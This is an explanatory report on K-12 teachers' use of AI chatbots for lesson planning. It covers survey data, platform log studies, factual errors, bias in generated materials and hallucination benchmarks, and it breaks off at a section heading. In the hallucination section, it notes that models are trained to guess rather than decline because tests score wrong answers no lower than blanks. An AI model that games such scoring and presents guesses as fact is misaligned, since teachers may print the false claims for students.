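# Teachers' use of AI chatbots for lesson planning: time saved, accuracy and student learning

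## Lesson planning, chatbots and what counts as learning

Lesson planning means deciding, before class, what students should learn, in what order, from which examples, and how to tell whether they have learned it. Many K-12 teachers (whose students are roughly 5 to 18 years old) now do part of this work with a chatbot, a general-purpose program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude that answers typed requests with text. Planning was already the biggest use that American teachers reported to the research group RAND, according to its researcher Julia Kaufman in *Teachers and Principals Are Turning to AI. Here's How* (Banerji, 2025).

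Suppose a seventh-grade teacher, whose students are about 12, sends a chatbot the message, or prompt, "Write a 50-minute lesson on adding fractions with different denominators." Within a minute or so, the chatbot returns a plan of a page or two. It begins with an objective, "Students will be able to add fractions with unlike denominators", a list of materials, and a five-minute warm-up with sums like 1/5 + 2/5. In the plan, the teacher then explains common denominators and works through 1/2 + 1/3 = 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6 at the board. The class does four more sums with help and ten without. The last few minutes are for a summary and an "exit ticket", a short question that students answer before they leave.

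That plan is made up, but its structure resembles that of real ChatGPT plans. In *ChatGPT’s Pedagogical Approach and the Potential for Hidden Curriculum*, Rubel and Goidel (2026) asked ChatGPT-4 for a five-lesson unit on probability for Grade 8. Their prompt told it to act as an experienced mathematics educator and write highly detailed plans, with a time for every part and a role for teacher and students. They ran this prompt and two variants three times each in December 2024, producing 45 lessons. Most of the lessons followed the same sequence: warm-up, introduction of the concept, guided practice, independent practice, summary. The result was much the same with fractions. In *What Kind of Mathematics Teacher is ChatGPT?*, Cameron and Mesiti (2024) had ChatGPT write four lessons on dividing fractions for students in years 7 or 8. The plans seemed suitable for identifying what to teach,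 but they gave too little detail on how to teach it meaningfully.

Both studies used models that are now old, and teachers can ask for more today than they could then. OpenAI's *Use the K-12 Educator Plugin to Create Classroom-Ready Instructional Materials* (2026) includes a sample prompt for a 50-minute Grade 7 lesson plan, a slide outline, a class activity and a student handout.

### The parts of a plan

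Planning the fractions lesson by hand involves at least five decisions. The teacher picks a goal, usually from the standards, the official statements of what students should know and be able to do in a subject and grade. She anticipates what students will get wrong, chooses examples, orders the tasks, and decides how to check who has understood.

Many children treat the top and bottom of a fraction as separate whole numbers, so they add 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops and the bottoms, and get 2/5. Researchers call this habit whole-number bias. *Designing a teacher-controlled AI Chabot for conceptual learning of fractions* (Rachmanidi and Misailidou, 2026) describes a practice program for primary pupils that draws on research about this bias. A teacher who expects this mistake will choose examples that make it easy to see. For positive fractions, adding tops and bottoms always gives a number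 between the two fractions, so the answer is always too small. A twelve-year-old can see this with 1/2 + 1/3, because 2/5 is less than the half she started with. But if the problem is 5/8 + 7/12, the same error gives 12/20, and hardly any pupils will notice that 12/20 is less than 5/8.

Four of the five decisions appear in the written plan: the goal as the objective at the top, the examples on the worksheet, the order as a schedule in minutes, and the check as the exit ticket. The fifth, anticipating mistakes, often goes unrecorded, as do the reasons for the other four. A worksheet that includes 1/2 + 1/3, for example, doesn't show why someone chose that sum. A teacher who receives a finished plan therefore has the results of these decisions but may not have made any of them.

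The educational psychologist Lee Shulman called the knowledge behind the unwritten part "pedagogical content knowledge". In *Those Who Understand*, an address to the American Educational Research Association, Shulman (1986) complained that researchers had studied how teachers manage classrooms and allocate time, but had stopped asking how teachers decide what to teach, how they represent it, and how they deal with misunderstanding. Pedagogical content knowledge includes the most useful ways of presenting a topic, such as analogies, examples and demonstrations. It also includes an understanding of what makes the topic easy or hard, including the ideas that students of different ages bring with them. Shulman imagined an exam that a good biology teacher would pass but a biology major could fail, because it would ask what preadolescents are most likely to misunderstand about photosynthesis and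 how to overcome it.

Two lesson plans can look alike and still differ on these points. The US Association of Mathematics Teacher Educators (AMTE, 2024) published a comparison of two AI-generated lessons on the same standard, dividing numbers of up to four digits by numbers of up to two. Both lessons had the same sections and an objective that restated the prompt. But the concepts and activities progressed differently, and one lesson did not call for place-value blocks, the physical pieces that represent ones, tens and hundreds.

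### How a language model writes a plan

A chatbot uses a language model to produce text. A speaker at a session for teachers at ACMI, the Australian museum of screen culture, compared the model to "a supercharged predictive text", which is a fair start, though the speaker conceded that it was very simplistic. During training, a computer processes an enormous collection of text and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Further training then gets the model to respond to requests in conversation.

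When the teacher sends her prompt, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the prompt and whatever it has produced so far. The program picks one piece, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "Students will be able to", words like "add", "identify" and "explain" are likely. After a section of guided practice, a heading for independent practice is likely, because so many published plans have one. Current chatbots can also work through a problem at length before they answer, search the web or run a calculation, but the reply still comes out piece by piece. The element of chance is why Rubel and Goidel ran each prompt three times. (A likely continuation is also not always a true one, hence the factual errors.)

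This partly explains why the plans look so conventional. Fewer classrooms are built around students' own discussion and reasoning than around a teacher's explanation, and Rubel and Goidel suggest that the training text reflects this. That is a reasonable inference, but they did not inspect the training text. The pattern extends beyond ChatGPT and mathematics. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) covered high-school physics plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the plans' objectives resembled those of a basic textbook.

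The training text contains nothing about this teacher's class. Unless she supplies the information, the model cannot account for the four students who arrived last month with little English, or for the half of the class that did not use fraction strips last year when the other half did. A chatbot can usually list common misconceptions about fractions, since researchers have published so much about them, but it cannot identify which ones her students hold without information from her. OpenAI therefore tells teachers to provide the grade, objective, standards and source materials, and to review the result. Some products supply part of this information. Claude for Teachers, a version of Anthropic's chatbot for American schools, connects to the standards of all 50 states and the smaller skills beneath each standard, but the teacher still has to provide information about the class.

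A little context in a prompt can change a lesson plan considerably, and not always in ways the teacher intended. Rubel and Goidel tested one version of their prompt that said the students attended a successful school with high mathematics scores, and another that described a struggling school with low scores. All versions said the students were on grade level. The "successful" lessons brought in extra mathematical concepts and more advanced technology. The "struggling" lessons paid more attention to feelings and encouragement, which accounted for 11 of the 141 verbs telling the teacher what to do, compared with 1 of 108 in the "successful" lessons and none of 119 in the lessons with no school description. The "struggling" lessons also had more instructions to monitor, support or assess students than the "successful" ones, but these made up 18% of the verbs in both, compared with 5% in the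 lessons with no description. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only three units per version. Still, a teacher who mentions her school's test scores may get different mathematics for her students, and she would have no reason to notice unless she ran the prompt both ways.

### Meaningful learning

Whether a lesson plan is good depends on what students are meant to get from it. The most important distinction here is one the American psychologist David Ausubel drew in the 1960s between rote learning, in which a student memorises new material as it stands, and meaningful learning, in which she connects it to ideas she already has, in a way that makes sense and doesn't depend on the exact wording. For Ausubel, meaningful learning required a student who is disposed to make the connection, material that is logically coherent, and a relevant idea the student already has.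 The rule for adding fractions, "Find a common denominator, convert, add the tops", is coherent enough, but a student who has never thought of 1/3 as an amount with a place on the number line has nothing to connect it to and can only memorise it.

Ausubel wrote in 1968 that "the most important single factor influencing learning is what the learner already knows." The publisher Headline quotes this sentence, his best known, in presenting a book on his theory. In *Meaningful Learning and Retention*, Ausubel and Fitzgerald (1961) call this prior knowledge cognitive structure, meaning how well organised, stable and clear a person's knowledge of a subject is. Some of the evidence came from experiments in which undergraduates read a short, general introduction before an unfamiliar text. They learned and retained more of the text than students who had read a different introduction. Ausubel and Fitzgerald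 admitted that there were extremely few long-term studies in schools.

Ausubel was mostly concerned with how students learn material that someone presents to them, in speech or in print, and he thought such learning could be fully meaningful. So a chatbot's lesson doesn't lead to rote learning just because it has a conventional structure, with the teacher explaining the material. Whether students learn meaningfully depends on whether the explanation connects to something they already know.

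Tests can show whether students can use what they have learned or only remember it. Mayer (2002), in *Rote Versus Meaningful Learning*, distinguishes retention, the ability to remember material much as the teacher presented it, from transfer, the ability to use it to solve new problems, answer new questions or learn something further. He imagines three students who read the same chapter on electrical circuits. Amy skims it, remembers little and cannot solve problems. Becky memorises the key facts and can list the parts of a circuit, but cannot use this knowledge to solve problems. Carla remembers the material and can use it, and she is the only one of the three whose learning is meaningful.

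For the fractions lesson, a retention test would be ten more sums like those on the worksheet. A transfer test might ask students to estimate, without calculating, whether 5/6 + 8/9 is closest to 1, 2, 13 or 15. Each fraction is nearly 1, so the answer is 2. The wrong answers 13 and 15 come from adding only the numerators or only the denominators. A student could get all ten sums right on the retention test and still choose 13 on the transfer test.

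### Bloom's taxonomy

Teachers and researchers often use Bloom's taxonomy, a list of six kinds of thinking, to describe what a task requires. Benjamin Bloom, who helped run examinations at the University of Chicago, wanted universities to be able to share test questions that measured the same objective, and he and a group of measurement specialists published the taxonomy in 1956. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) describes the 2001 version, now the one most often used, which turned the six names into verbs and put Create at the top.

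In the table, the Remember task comes from *Can AI Tools Transform Low-Demand Math Tasks?* (2026) and the Understand task from *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026). Both papers use a scheme of levels other than Bloom's, so the match is approximate.

| Level | What the student does | A fractions task |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieves something from memory | Give the decimal and percent equivalents of 1/2 and 1/4. |
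| Understand | Works out what something means | Use a 10 × 10 grid to find the decimal and percent equivalents of 3/8. |
| Apply | Carries out a procedure | Calculate 2/3 + 1/4. |
| Analyze | Breaks material into parts and sees how they relate | A recipe for 6 people takes 2/3 cup of milk, 1/4 cup of oil and 2 cups of flour. Which numbers do you need to find the total amount of liquid? |
| Evaluate | Judges against a criterion | A classmate writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Without working out the sum, decide whether this can be right, and defend your decision. |
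| Create | Puts elements together into something new | Devise a method for finding three different fractions, each with 1 on top, that add up to exactly 1. |

Educators call Analyze, Evaluate and Create higher-order thinking. Bloom's group assumed that students had to master each level before the next, but the revisers dropped that requirement, and Krathwohl points out that explaining something (Understand) can be harder than carrying out a familiar procedure (Apply). Mayer ties only Remember to retention and the other five levels, increasingly, to transfer, so a lesson can promote meaningful learning without reaching the top three. A task's level also depends on what students have already seen. If the teacher has just shown the class why 2/5 is wrong, the Evaluate task in the table becomes a Remember task, even though its wording is the same. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about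 studies that sort lesson plans by their verbs.

People wrote recall-heavy lessons long before chatbots existed. Krathwohl reports that when researchers used the original taxonomy to classify the objectives and test questions in existing curricula, they almost always found a heavy emphasis on recognising and recalling information. A model that learned from such material would probably reproduce that emphasis.

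### Time, correctness and learning

When people say that chatbots help with planning, they may mean that teachers spend less time on it, that the materials are correct, or that students learn more. Each needs its own measurement. Measurements of time should include the time teachers spend checking and rewriting. Correctness is measured by comparing the materials with the facts and the standards. Learning can only be measured by what students can do afterwards, preferably with tests of transfer as well as retention. In her interview with Banerji, Kaufman asked whether AI was improving efficiency or improving teaching and learning. She did not object to efficiency, but thought that far too little was known about learning.

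Researchers usually report effects on learning in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If a test has an average of 60 and an SD of 15, and the scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of students score between 45 and 75. The size of an effect is the treatment group's average minus the comparison group's average, divided by the SD. If classes with chatbot-drafted lessons average 63 and other classes 60, the effect is 3/15, or 0.2 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare results from different tests, but the choice of test still matters, because a test that repeats sums from the worksheet will tend to show a larger gain than one with unfamiliar problems.

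The fractions lesson can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the teacher uses the chatbot's plan unchanged. She saves most of an hour, every sum on the worksheet is right, and the next day her students add fractions with few mistakes. But when she asks about 5/6 + 8/9, a third of them choose 13. A colleague spots a wrong answer in his chatbot plan's key and spends twenty minutes checking the rest. That uses up most of the time he saved, but his students never see the error, so it doesn't affect their learning. Another colleague spends a whole evening planning by hand and builds her lesson around the 2/5 mistake. Her lesson takes the longest to plan, but her students may well be the ones who choose 2, which is the better estimate.

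## Who uses chatbots and what they ask for

About six in ten American teachers use AI for some part of their work. That share rose quickly before 2025 and has barely changed since. RAND found that 18% of US teachers were using AI tools for teaching in fall 2023, and that 25% of English, maths and science teachers used them in the 2023-24 school year. Gallup surveys put the share of all teachers at 60% in 2024-25 (*Teaching for Tomorrow*, 2025) and 59% in 2025-26 (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*).

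The most useful single survey series comes from the research centre of Education Week, an American newspaper for educators. It counts teachers who say they use AI "a little", "some" or "a lot". *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports that this share was 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, so nearly all of the growth happened within about a year. In November 2026 the centre found that use had held steady over the past year (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*). A survey by HMH, a company that sells teaching materials to schools, instead found that use among educators rose from 67% to 80% (*The Educator Confidence Report Findings You Might Have Scrolled Past*).

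Teachers in England seem to use AI more. Teacher Tapp, an app that asks teachers three multiple-choice questions a day, asked between 8,000 and 10,000 of them about AI in November and December 2025. Wespieser reports in *From novelty to normal* that only 12% had never used AI for schoolwork and that a majority used it every week. Non-users were most common in special schools and alternative provision (28%) and least common among teachers of 7- to 11-year-olds (8%).

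Differences between groups of teachers in the United States are fairly modest. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 66% of high school teachers and 69% of early-career teachers used AI, as did 65% of teachers in suburban schools and 57% in towns and rural areas. *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* (Utecht, 2026) reports that use in the 2026 survey was highest among educators in their forties (67%) and lowest among those aged 60 or over (46%).

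### What counts as using AI

These percentages come from different survey questions, and some of the gaps between them are mostly due to wording. Gallup's 2025 question covered both chatbots and adaptive learning systems, which adjust practice exercises to each student. A maths teacher whose class practises on one of these systems could truthfully answer yes without ever having used a chatbot.

A second difference is how much use it takes to count. The company TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials, polled 11,500 educators around the world, and THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) takes its headline from the result. But 22% of the respondents had tried AI only once or twice. Leave them out and 58% remain, which is very close to Gallup's number. (About a fifth of the respondents were administrators or support staff anyway.)

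The gap between surveys is bigger for 2024-25, the year of Gallup's 60%. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, in which 85% of teachers had used AI that year. Gallup asked only about use for work or teaching, whereas GovTech describes the 85% simply as teachers who used AI. If that figure includes teachers who used AI only for personal tasks, that would help explain the 25-point difference.

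Even Gallup's two figures are hard to compare, because they come from different samples. Malek Ash reports in *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* that the 2025 sample was 2,232 public school teachers from a panel that RAND maintains. The 2026 sample was 1,952 "K-12 educators" from Gallup's own panel, who answered in July and August about the school year that had just ended. A one-point drop between such different samples is not meaningful, and the difference in samples could easily hide a real change of a few points in either direction. The evidence for a plateau comes more from the Education Week series.

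The share of teachers who report using AI depends on the question, even within a single poll. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 545 American teachers for the broadcaster NPR in April and May 2026 (*NPR Education and AI Survey*, 2026). While 62% said they had used AI to help with some part of their work, 53% said they used it for planning, preparation or administration on at least one day in an average school week, and only 8% said they did so on all five. The margin of error is five points either way, so the 62% is compatible with Gallup's 59%.

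Surveys suggest that perhaps a third of American teachers and half of English ones have planned lessons with AI at some point. In the Ipsos poll, 52% of the teachers who had used AI had used it to write or plan lessons and units, or about 32% of all teachers. Gallup found in 2025 that 37% of teachers used AI at least monthly when preparing to teach, which is a broader activity than writing plans. In England, 54% of the teachers who had used AI had used it for lesson planning, or nearly half of all teachers. Some of these teachers will have used tools other than general chatbots, but most teachers in England still rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot rather than on products made for schools.

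The share of *lessons* that teachers plan with AI is much smaller. Teacher Tapp asked about the most recent lesson each teacher had planned, and 14% had used AI for it: 13% for part of the plan and 1% for all of it. This is consistent with most teachers using AI weekly. A teacher who drafts one of her 20 weekly lessons with a chatbot is a weekly user, but there is only a 1 in 20 chance that it was the last lesson she planned. Wespieser concludes that AI gives teachers a starting point and does not replace their judgement. The 14% figure isn't enough to establish that, since teachers may use a chatbot's plan unchanged, but it does rule out the claim that chatbots now plan most lessons in England.

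Teachers could also be using chatbots more intensively even if the share who use them stays flat. A teacher who asked for one quiz in 2025 and now drafts every unit with a chatbot counts once in both years. In spring 2025, 32% of teachers surveyed by Gallup used AI at least weekly, and a year later 53% of those surveyed by Ipsos used it on at least one day of an average week. Some of that difference may be real growth, but Gallup asked separately about nine tasks while Ipsos asked one broad question about preparation and administration, so comparing the two polls doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

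### Common and rare tasks

The table lists the tasks in the three surveys that asked about them in the most detail. The Gallup column cannot be compared directly with the other two because its percentages are of all teachers, including the 40% who did not use AI.

| Task | Gallup, US, spring 2025 (all teachers, at least monthly) | Ipsos, US, spring 2026 (AI users) | Wespieser, England, late 2025 (AI users) |
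|---|---|---|---|
| Planning or preparing lessons | 37% | 52% | 54% |
| Worksheets, quizzes and tests | 33% worksheets, 25% assessments | 69% | 50% quizzes, 45% test materials |
| Adapting materials or plans to students | 28% | 40% | – |
| Administrative work | 28% | 42% | – |
| Letters to parents and reports | – | 41% | 41% letters, 39% reports |
| Marking and feedback | 16% | 15% | 46% |
| Teaching itself | 14% (one-to-one) | – | 11% |
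| Analysing student data | 12% | – | – |

The common tasks all produce a document that the teacher can check before anyone else reads it, which is harder to do when using AI in a live lesson. In the Ipsos poll, 74% of teachers did not use AI during lessons on any day of an average week, compared with 44% who did not use it for preparation or administration. Teachers rarely use chatbots to analyse students' results, perhaps partly because they must first give the chatbot the results, though none of the three surveys included a question about this.

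The table's 46% figure for marking in England is odd. It is three times the American figure, and it appears near the bottom of a list that otherwise runs from the most common task to the least. Wespieser adds that this use is "more limited in depth" and concludes that most use of AI is not in marking. Either many English teachers have used AI for marking only lightly, or the number is a misprint, so it is weak evidence of how much they rely on AI for marking.

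What teachers ask for also depends on the age group and subject they teach. Primary teachers in England, who plan for many subjects, most often use AI for lesson planning (61%) and for reports and images (55% each). Secondary teachers use it more for quizzes (64%) and test materials (54%). Around four in five science and humanities teachers make quizzes with it, but fewer maths teachers do. Wespieser suggests this is because they already have specialist software and because language models are limited at accurate calculation. Current models calculate more accurately than the ones many teachers first tried, but a teacher who gave up on ChatGPT after a wrong answer in 2024 may not have tried it again.

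### What teachers type

Surveys depend on what teachers remember and what they think counts as AI. The companies that run AI platforms for teachers also have logs of what their users typed. In *Decoding Instructional Dialogue*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) analysed logs from Colleague AI, a platform that anyone can join and that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. Their main dataset is 104,266 messages from 13,071 conversations in May 2025.

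That is an average of eight messages per conversation, about four each from the teacher and the chatbot. So the single prompt for a fractions lesson is not typical of these users, who often went back to refine a draft. The average doesn't show how many stopped after one reply, and a few very long conversations could have raised it.

Nobody could read 104,266 messages by hand, so the researchers had a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, label them. They first worked out a list of categories with the model's help, from smaller samples, and matched it to the frameworks that American schools use to evaluate teachers. A conversation could have several labels, so the shares add up to far more than 100%:

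- teaching methods, such as explaining a concept or encouraging inquiry: 79.7% of conversations
- creating or adapting content: 76.1%
- assessment and feedback: 46.9%
- the needs of particular students: 43.3%
- other professional work, such as messages to families: 34.2%

Teachers asked for help with planning in 63.8% of conversations, making it the largest activity within the content category. In 36.9%, they asked for help with making a lesson accessible or with differentiation, which means adapting it for students with different levels, languages or needs. Teachers making these requests tended to describe their students, for example as learning English or working below grade level, which gave the model details about the class that it would otherwise lack.

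Liu and colleagues also compared what teachers asked for with what the whole conversation contained. Critical thinking and inquiry appeared in teachers' own messages in 42.4% of conversations, and in 67.6% when the chatbot's replies were included. So in about a quarter of conversations, the chatbot introduced something the model labelled as critical thinking that the teacher hadn't asked for. Liu and colleagues see this as the chatbot enriching the teacher's plans.

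There is reason to doubt that reading, because two trained people who labelled the same replies independently reached a kappa of only 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa for teachers' requests was 0.59. The model did about as well as the people on replies (0.34) and worse on requests (0.38), and it tended to add broad labels that the people left out. Agreement rose above 0.8 when people checked the model's labels instead of choosing their own, but accepting a plausible label is easier than coming up with the same one. The shares are reliable enough to show that planning is common and recipes are rare, but not to show that a chatbot made lessons more demanding. A discussion question that looks like critical thinking may require very little thought from a class. Two of the researchers also work for the company behind the platform.

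A much larger set of logs comes from MagicSchool, a platform with more than 80 tools for teachers. In *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*, Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues studied about 87,000 American educators, the 5% who visited on the most days between May 2023 and November 2025. The cutoff for this group was 52 days, which is less than two days a month over the whole period, and the other 95% of users visited on fewer days.

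These teachers used Raina, a general chatbot, more than any other tool, in about 18% of all threads (separate conversations). The second most used tool rewrites a text to be shorter or easier to read, and the third drafts feedback on students' writing. Elementary teachers used the rewriting tool more than Raina. They also wrote more emails and other messages than middle and high school teachers, who made more quizzes, worksheets and feedback.

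Martinez Claeys and colleagues point out that at every level some categories of tool, such as feedback and assessment, were used more than the chatbot category. They take this as a sign that teachers get more value from tools built for one task. The comparison slightly disadvantages Raina, which makes up nearly the whole chatbot category, while the other categories pool many tools. Teachers may also click a quiz button because they saw it first, not because they find it more useful than a chatbot.

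Writing feedback ranks surprisingly high in the logs, since only 15% of the AI users in the Ipsos poll had used AI for grading or written feedback. This could be partly because an English teacher who uses a chatbot to draft comments on 30 essays counts once in a survey but may open many threads, which the logs count separately. The teachers in the logs are also unusually keen users.

These logs are better evidence of what committed users ask for than of what most teachers do. The users chose to join a platform for AI in teaching, and MagicSchool's top 5% kept using it. Elementary teachers make up about half of American teachers but only 32% of that top 5%. Colleague AI's users included school leaders and people teaching at home. The tools each platform offers, and the way it presents them, also influence what users ask for, and the logs don't include what the same teachers typed into ordinary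 ChatGPT.

### Hopes and worries

Most teachers who use AI say it helps their own work. In the Ipsos poll, 69% of them said it made them more productive and efficient, and 72% said it had improved their teaching materials, though most of that 72% said it had improved them "a little". When Gallup asked teachers in 2025 about AI's possible benefits, they were most hopeful about making materials accessible to students with disabilities (57%), followed by a lighter workload and better real-time feedback for students (50% each).

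Teachers are much more negative about AI in schools as a whole. In the Ipsos poll, 9% of teachers thought AI's effect on K-12 education was positive, 40% thought it was negative and 49% thought it was mixed. Only 32% agreed that AI was making them a better teacher, while 52% disagreed.

Most of the worries in the poll are about students' use of AI, so teachers can hold them and still use a chatbot for their own work, such as writing a quiz. More than half of the teachers said that AI is mostly a shortcut students use to avoid work (55%), that it makes critical thinking harder to learn (54%), that it makes it harder to assess what students know (57%) and that it erodes trust between students and teachers (59%). In November 2026, Education Week published teachers' answers to its own survey, and *Teachers Debate AI in Classrooms* (Solis, 2026) described the same divide between AI as a timesaver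 and AI as a shortcut around learning.

Teachers' doubts about using AI themselves are more practical. Among the English teachers who had never used it, 56% mentioned the reliability of its information and 35% thought it would save no time because they would have to check the output. Only 19% said they lacked confidence in learning to use it. In *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), Michigan Public's report on the NPR poll, Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, is happy to have AI write multiple-choice questions. Joann Purcell, a maths teacher near Chicago, says "I might as well just write the question myself" because she finds so many mistakes in AI's maths questions.

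Teachers who use AI are far more favourable towards it than those who don't. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 56% of teachers who had used AI that year supported its use in schools, compared with 16% of those who had not. Using AI may have won some of them over, but teachers who already liked the idea were also more likely to try it, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. The remaining non-users may be hard to persuade. Education Week (2026) asked 651 teachers in February and March how eager they were to learn more about using AI in their teaching, and 37% answered "slightly" or "not at all". *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Malek Ash and Senseman) reports that only 18% of teachers in a Gallup survey from the same weeks had received any formal guidance on AI from their school's administrators.

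## Factual errors and bias in generated materials

More than half of the English teachers who had never used AI doubted the reliability of its information. Their doubt is reasonable, since every chatbot sometimes produces false statements. It is much harder to say how often this happens in a worksheet or quiz. Researchers have measured how readily models guess at facts, and a few have counted errors in exercises, feedback and tutoring messages, finding rates from about one in 700 to one in 14.

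### Why models write fluent falsehoods

A hallucination is a false statement, source or answer that a language model presents as fact. Hallucinations follow fairly directly from the way a model produces text, one likely piece after another. Nearly every sentence in the training text helped the model learn grammar and tone, but it could learn a particular fact only from the sentences that contained it. Many sentences mention the boiling point of water, while perhaps one, or none, mentions the year a small town's first school opened.

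Suppose a teacher asks for a reading passage on the history of her town, and the model has written "The first school opened in". A year will almost certainly come next, but the model might give 1871 a probability of 9%, 1868 a probability of 8%, and spread the rest over dozens of other years. The program picks one of them, and the teacher sees only the finished sentence, which looks the same as it would if the model had put 99% on the right year.

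The model could instead produce "I don't know when the first school opened", and developers can train models to do this more often. But they also have a reason not to, because many tests of models score a wrong answer no lower than a blank. On such a test, a model that always guesses will tend to outscore one that has learned just as much but sometimes declines to answer.

Quizzes can also contain errors because the model writes the question, the four options and the answer key one after another, and all of them have to agree. If the correct answer is 11/12 but the model writes the options before working that out, it may not include 11/12 among them. The key will still mark one of the options as correct. Current models can solve the problem first, which should make this mistake rarer.

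### Errors that matter in teaching materials

The most obvious errors are wrong facts. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors checked messages that the model LearnLM drafted for students. One draft gave 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed it to 3. A lesson can also mislead a class by leaving a false claim uncorrected. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, tested four AI tools for teachers. According to Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, the tools failed to debunk misinformation such as the story that Haitian immigrants were eating pets.

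A model can invent a source just as it can invent a date. References follow a predictable form, with a surname, a year and a title, so the model can fill in likely details and cite a book that doesn't exist. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens in school materials. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026) documents a case of a missing source in lessons that a language model scripted and a computer voice read aloud. The educator in charge had to add the official definition of a policy term and cite the government document it came from. The educator also had the narration say that the lesson's framework was developed for the course, since listeners might have taken it for an established one.

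A wrong answer key is worse than most errors because a student who got the question right will lose the mark and may conclude that she misunderstood. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, write maths problems for units from Grade 6 to Algebra II. Three other models then judged whether each problem was understandable, solvable and relevant to its unit. The judges often disagreed about multiple-choice problems with no correct answer among the options.

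Worked examples can fail in a similar way. In the computer-voiced lessons, the model's example of the framework was a choice of where to buy a drink. A shop had to be within a ten-minute walk, and all four shops in the example were. The educator noticed that the example misapplied the framework, but a student new to the framework could not have. Another draft had an error that anyone would notice, because it broke off mid-sentence in the second of five chapters.

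The best-documented fault with diagrams is that they are missing. Some of the problems that divided the judges in the maths study referred to a diagram that wasn't there. Diagrams can also have the wrong labels, but the published examples of bad images are mostly pictures rather than diagrams. Prothero (2025) reports in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*, written for Education Week, that when Common Sense Media's testers asked MagicSchool for a picture of a "thug", they got religious images of Jesus.

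Misread standards are harder to spot because the teacher has to know the standards herself. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers had Gemini K–12, the school version of Google's chatbot, grade student work. The grades did not match grade-level expectations, the standards or the teacher's marking criteria, but the accompanying comments sounded confident.

Accurate text can also be too hard for students to read. The testers put the average reading level of Gemini's output at 11th grade, where students are about 16 or 17. If a fifth-grade teacher copies such a passage into a worksheet, many of her ten-year-olds will not understand enough of it to learn anything. Tools that simplify text can make it too easy. Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programs, told Prothero that struggling readers also need text at their grade level, and that a whole school year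 of easier text will not bring them up to that level.

### How readily models guess

The most recent measurements of hallucination come from *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. An AI system used academic and industry sources to generate the 6,000 factual questions, which cover six domains. The benchmark rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, so a model scores higher by declining to answer than by answering incorrectly.

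The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it excludes questions the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, lists 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

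None of these figures is the share of all answers that were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions, and declined to answer most of the rest. Argon got 48% right and about 2% wrong.

In the October article, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Opus 5.5 an overall score of 48 but no accuracy figure. The overall score appears to be the percentage of answers right minus the percentage wrong, since that formula matches the published scores of both Gemini models to within a point. If so, Opus 5.5 must have got about 65% right and 17% wrong.

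| Model | Guessed, of the questions it did not get right | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

On these estimates, Opus 5.5 gave more right answers than Carbon but more than three times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A teacher who gets "I don't know" can look the fact up in a minute, but if the model gives her a wrong date, she may well print it for 30 students. For obscure facts she is probably better off with Carbon, which declines to answer more often, though in late October Google was offering both Gemini 4 models only to selected users.

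A model can get a rate near zero by declining to answer almost every question, so a low rate does not mean that it has learned a lot. On an earlier version of the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, but only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate.

Nor does the rate carry over to worksheets. The benchmark's questions are difficult enough that strong models miss a third or more of them, and most school content is far more familiar. Common Sense Media found Gemini K–12 generally accurate on core academic content such as maths problems and basic science, and less helpful on specialised topics and on subjects that need nuanced interpretation. The tendency to guess matters most when a teacher asks for something that few people have written about, like local history, the life of a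 minor scientist or the exact wording of a quotation. (It also matters less if the teacher supplies a trusted text for the chatbot to work from.)

### Counts of errors in exercises and feedback

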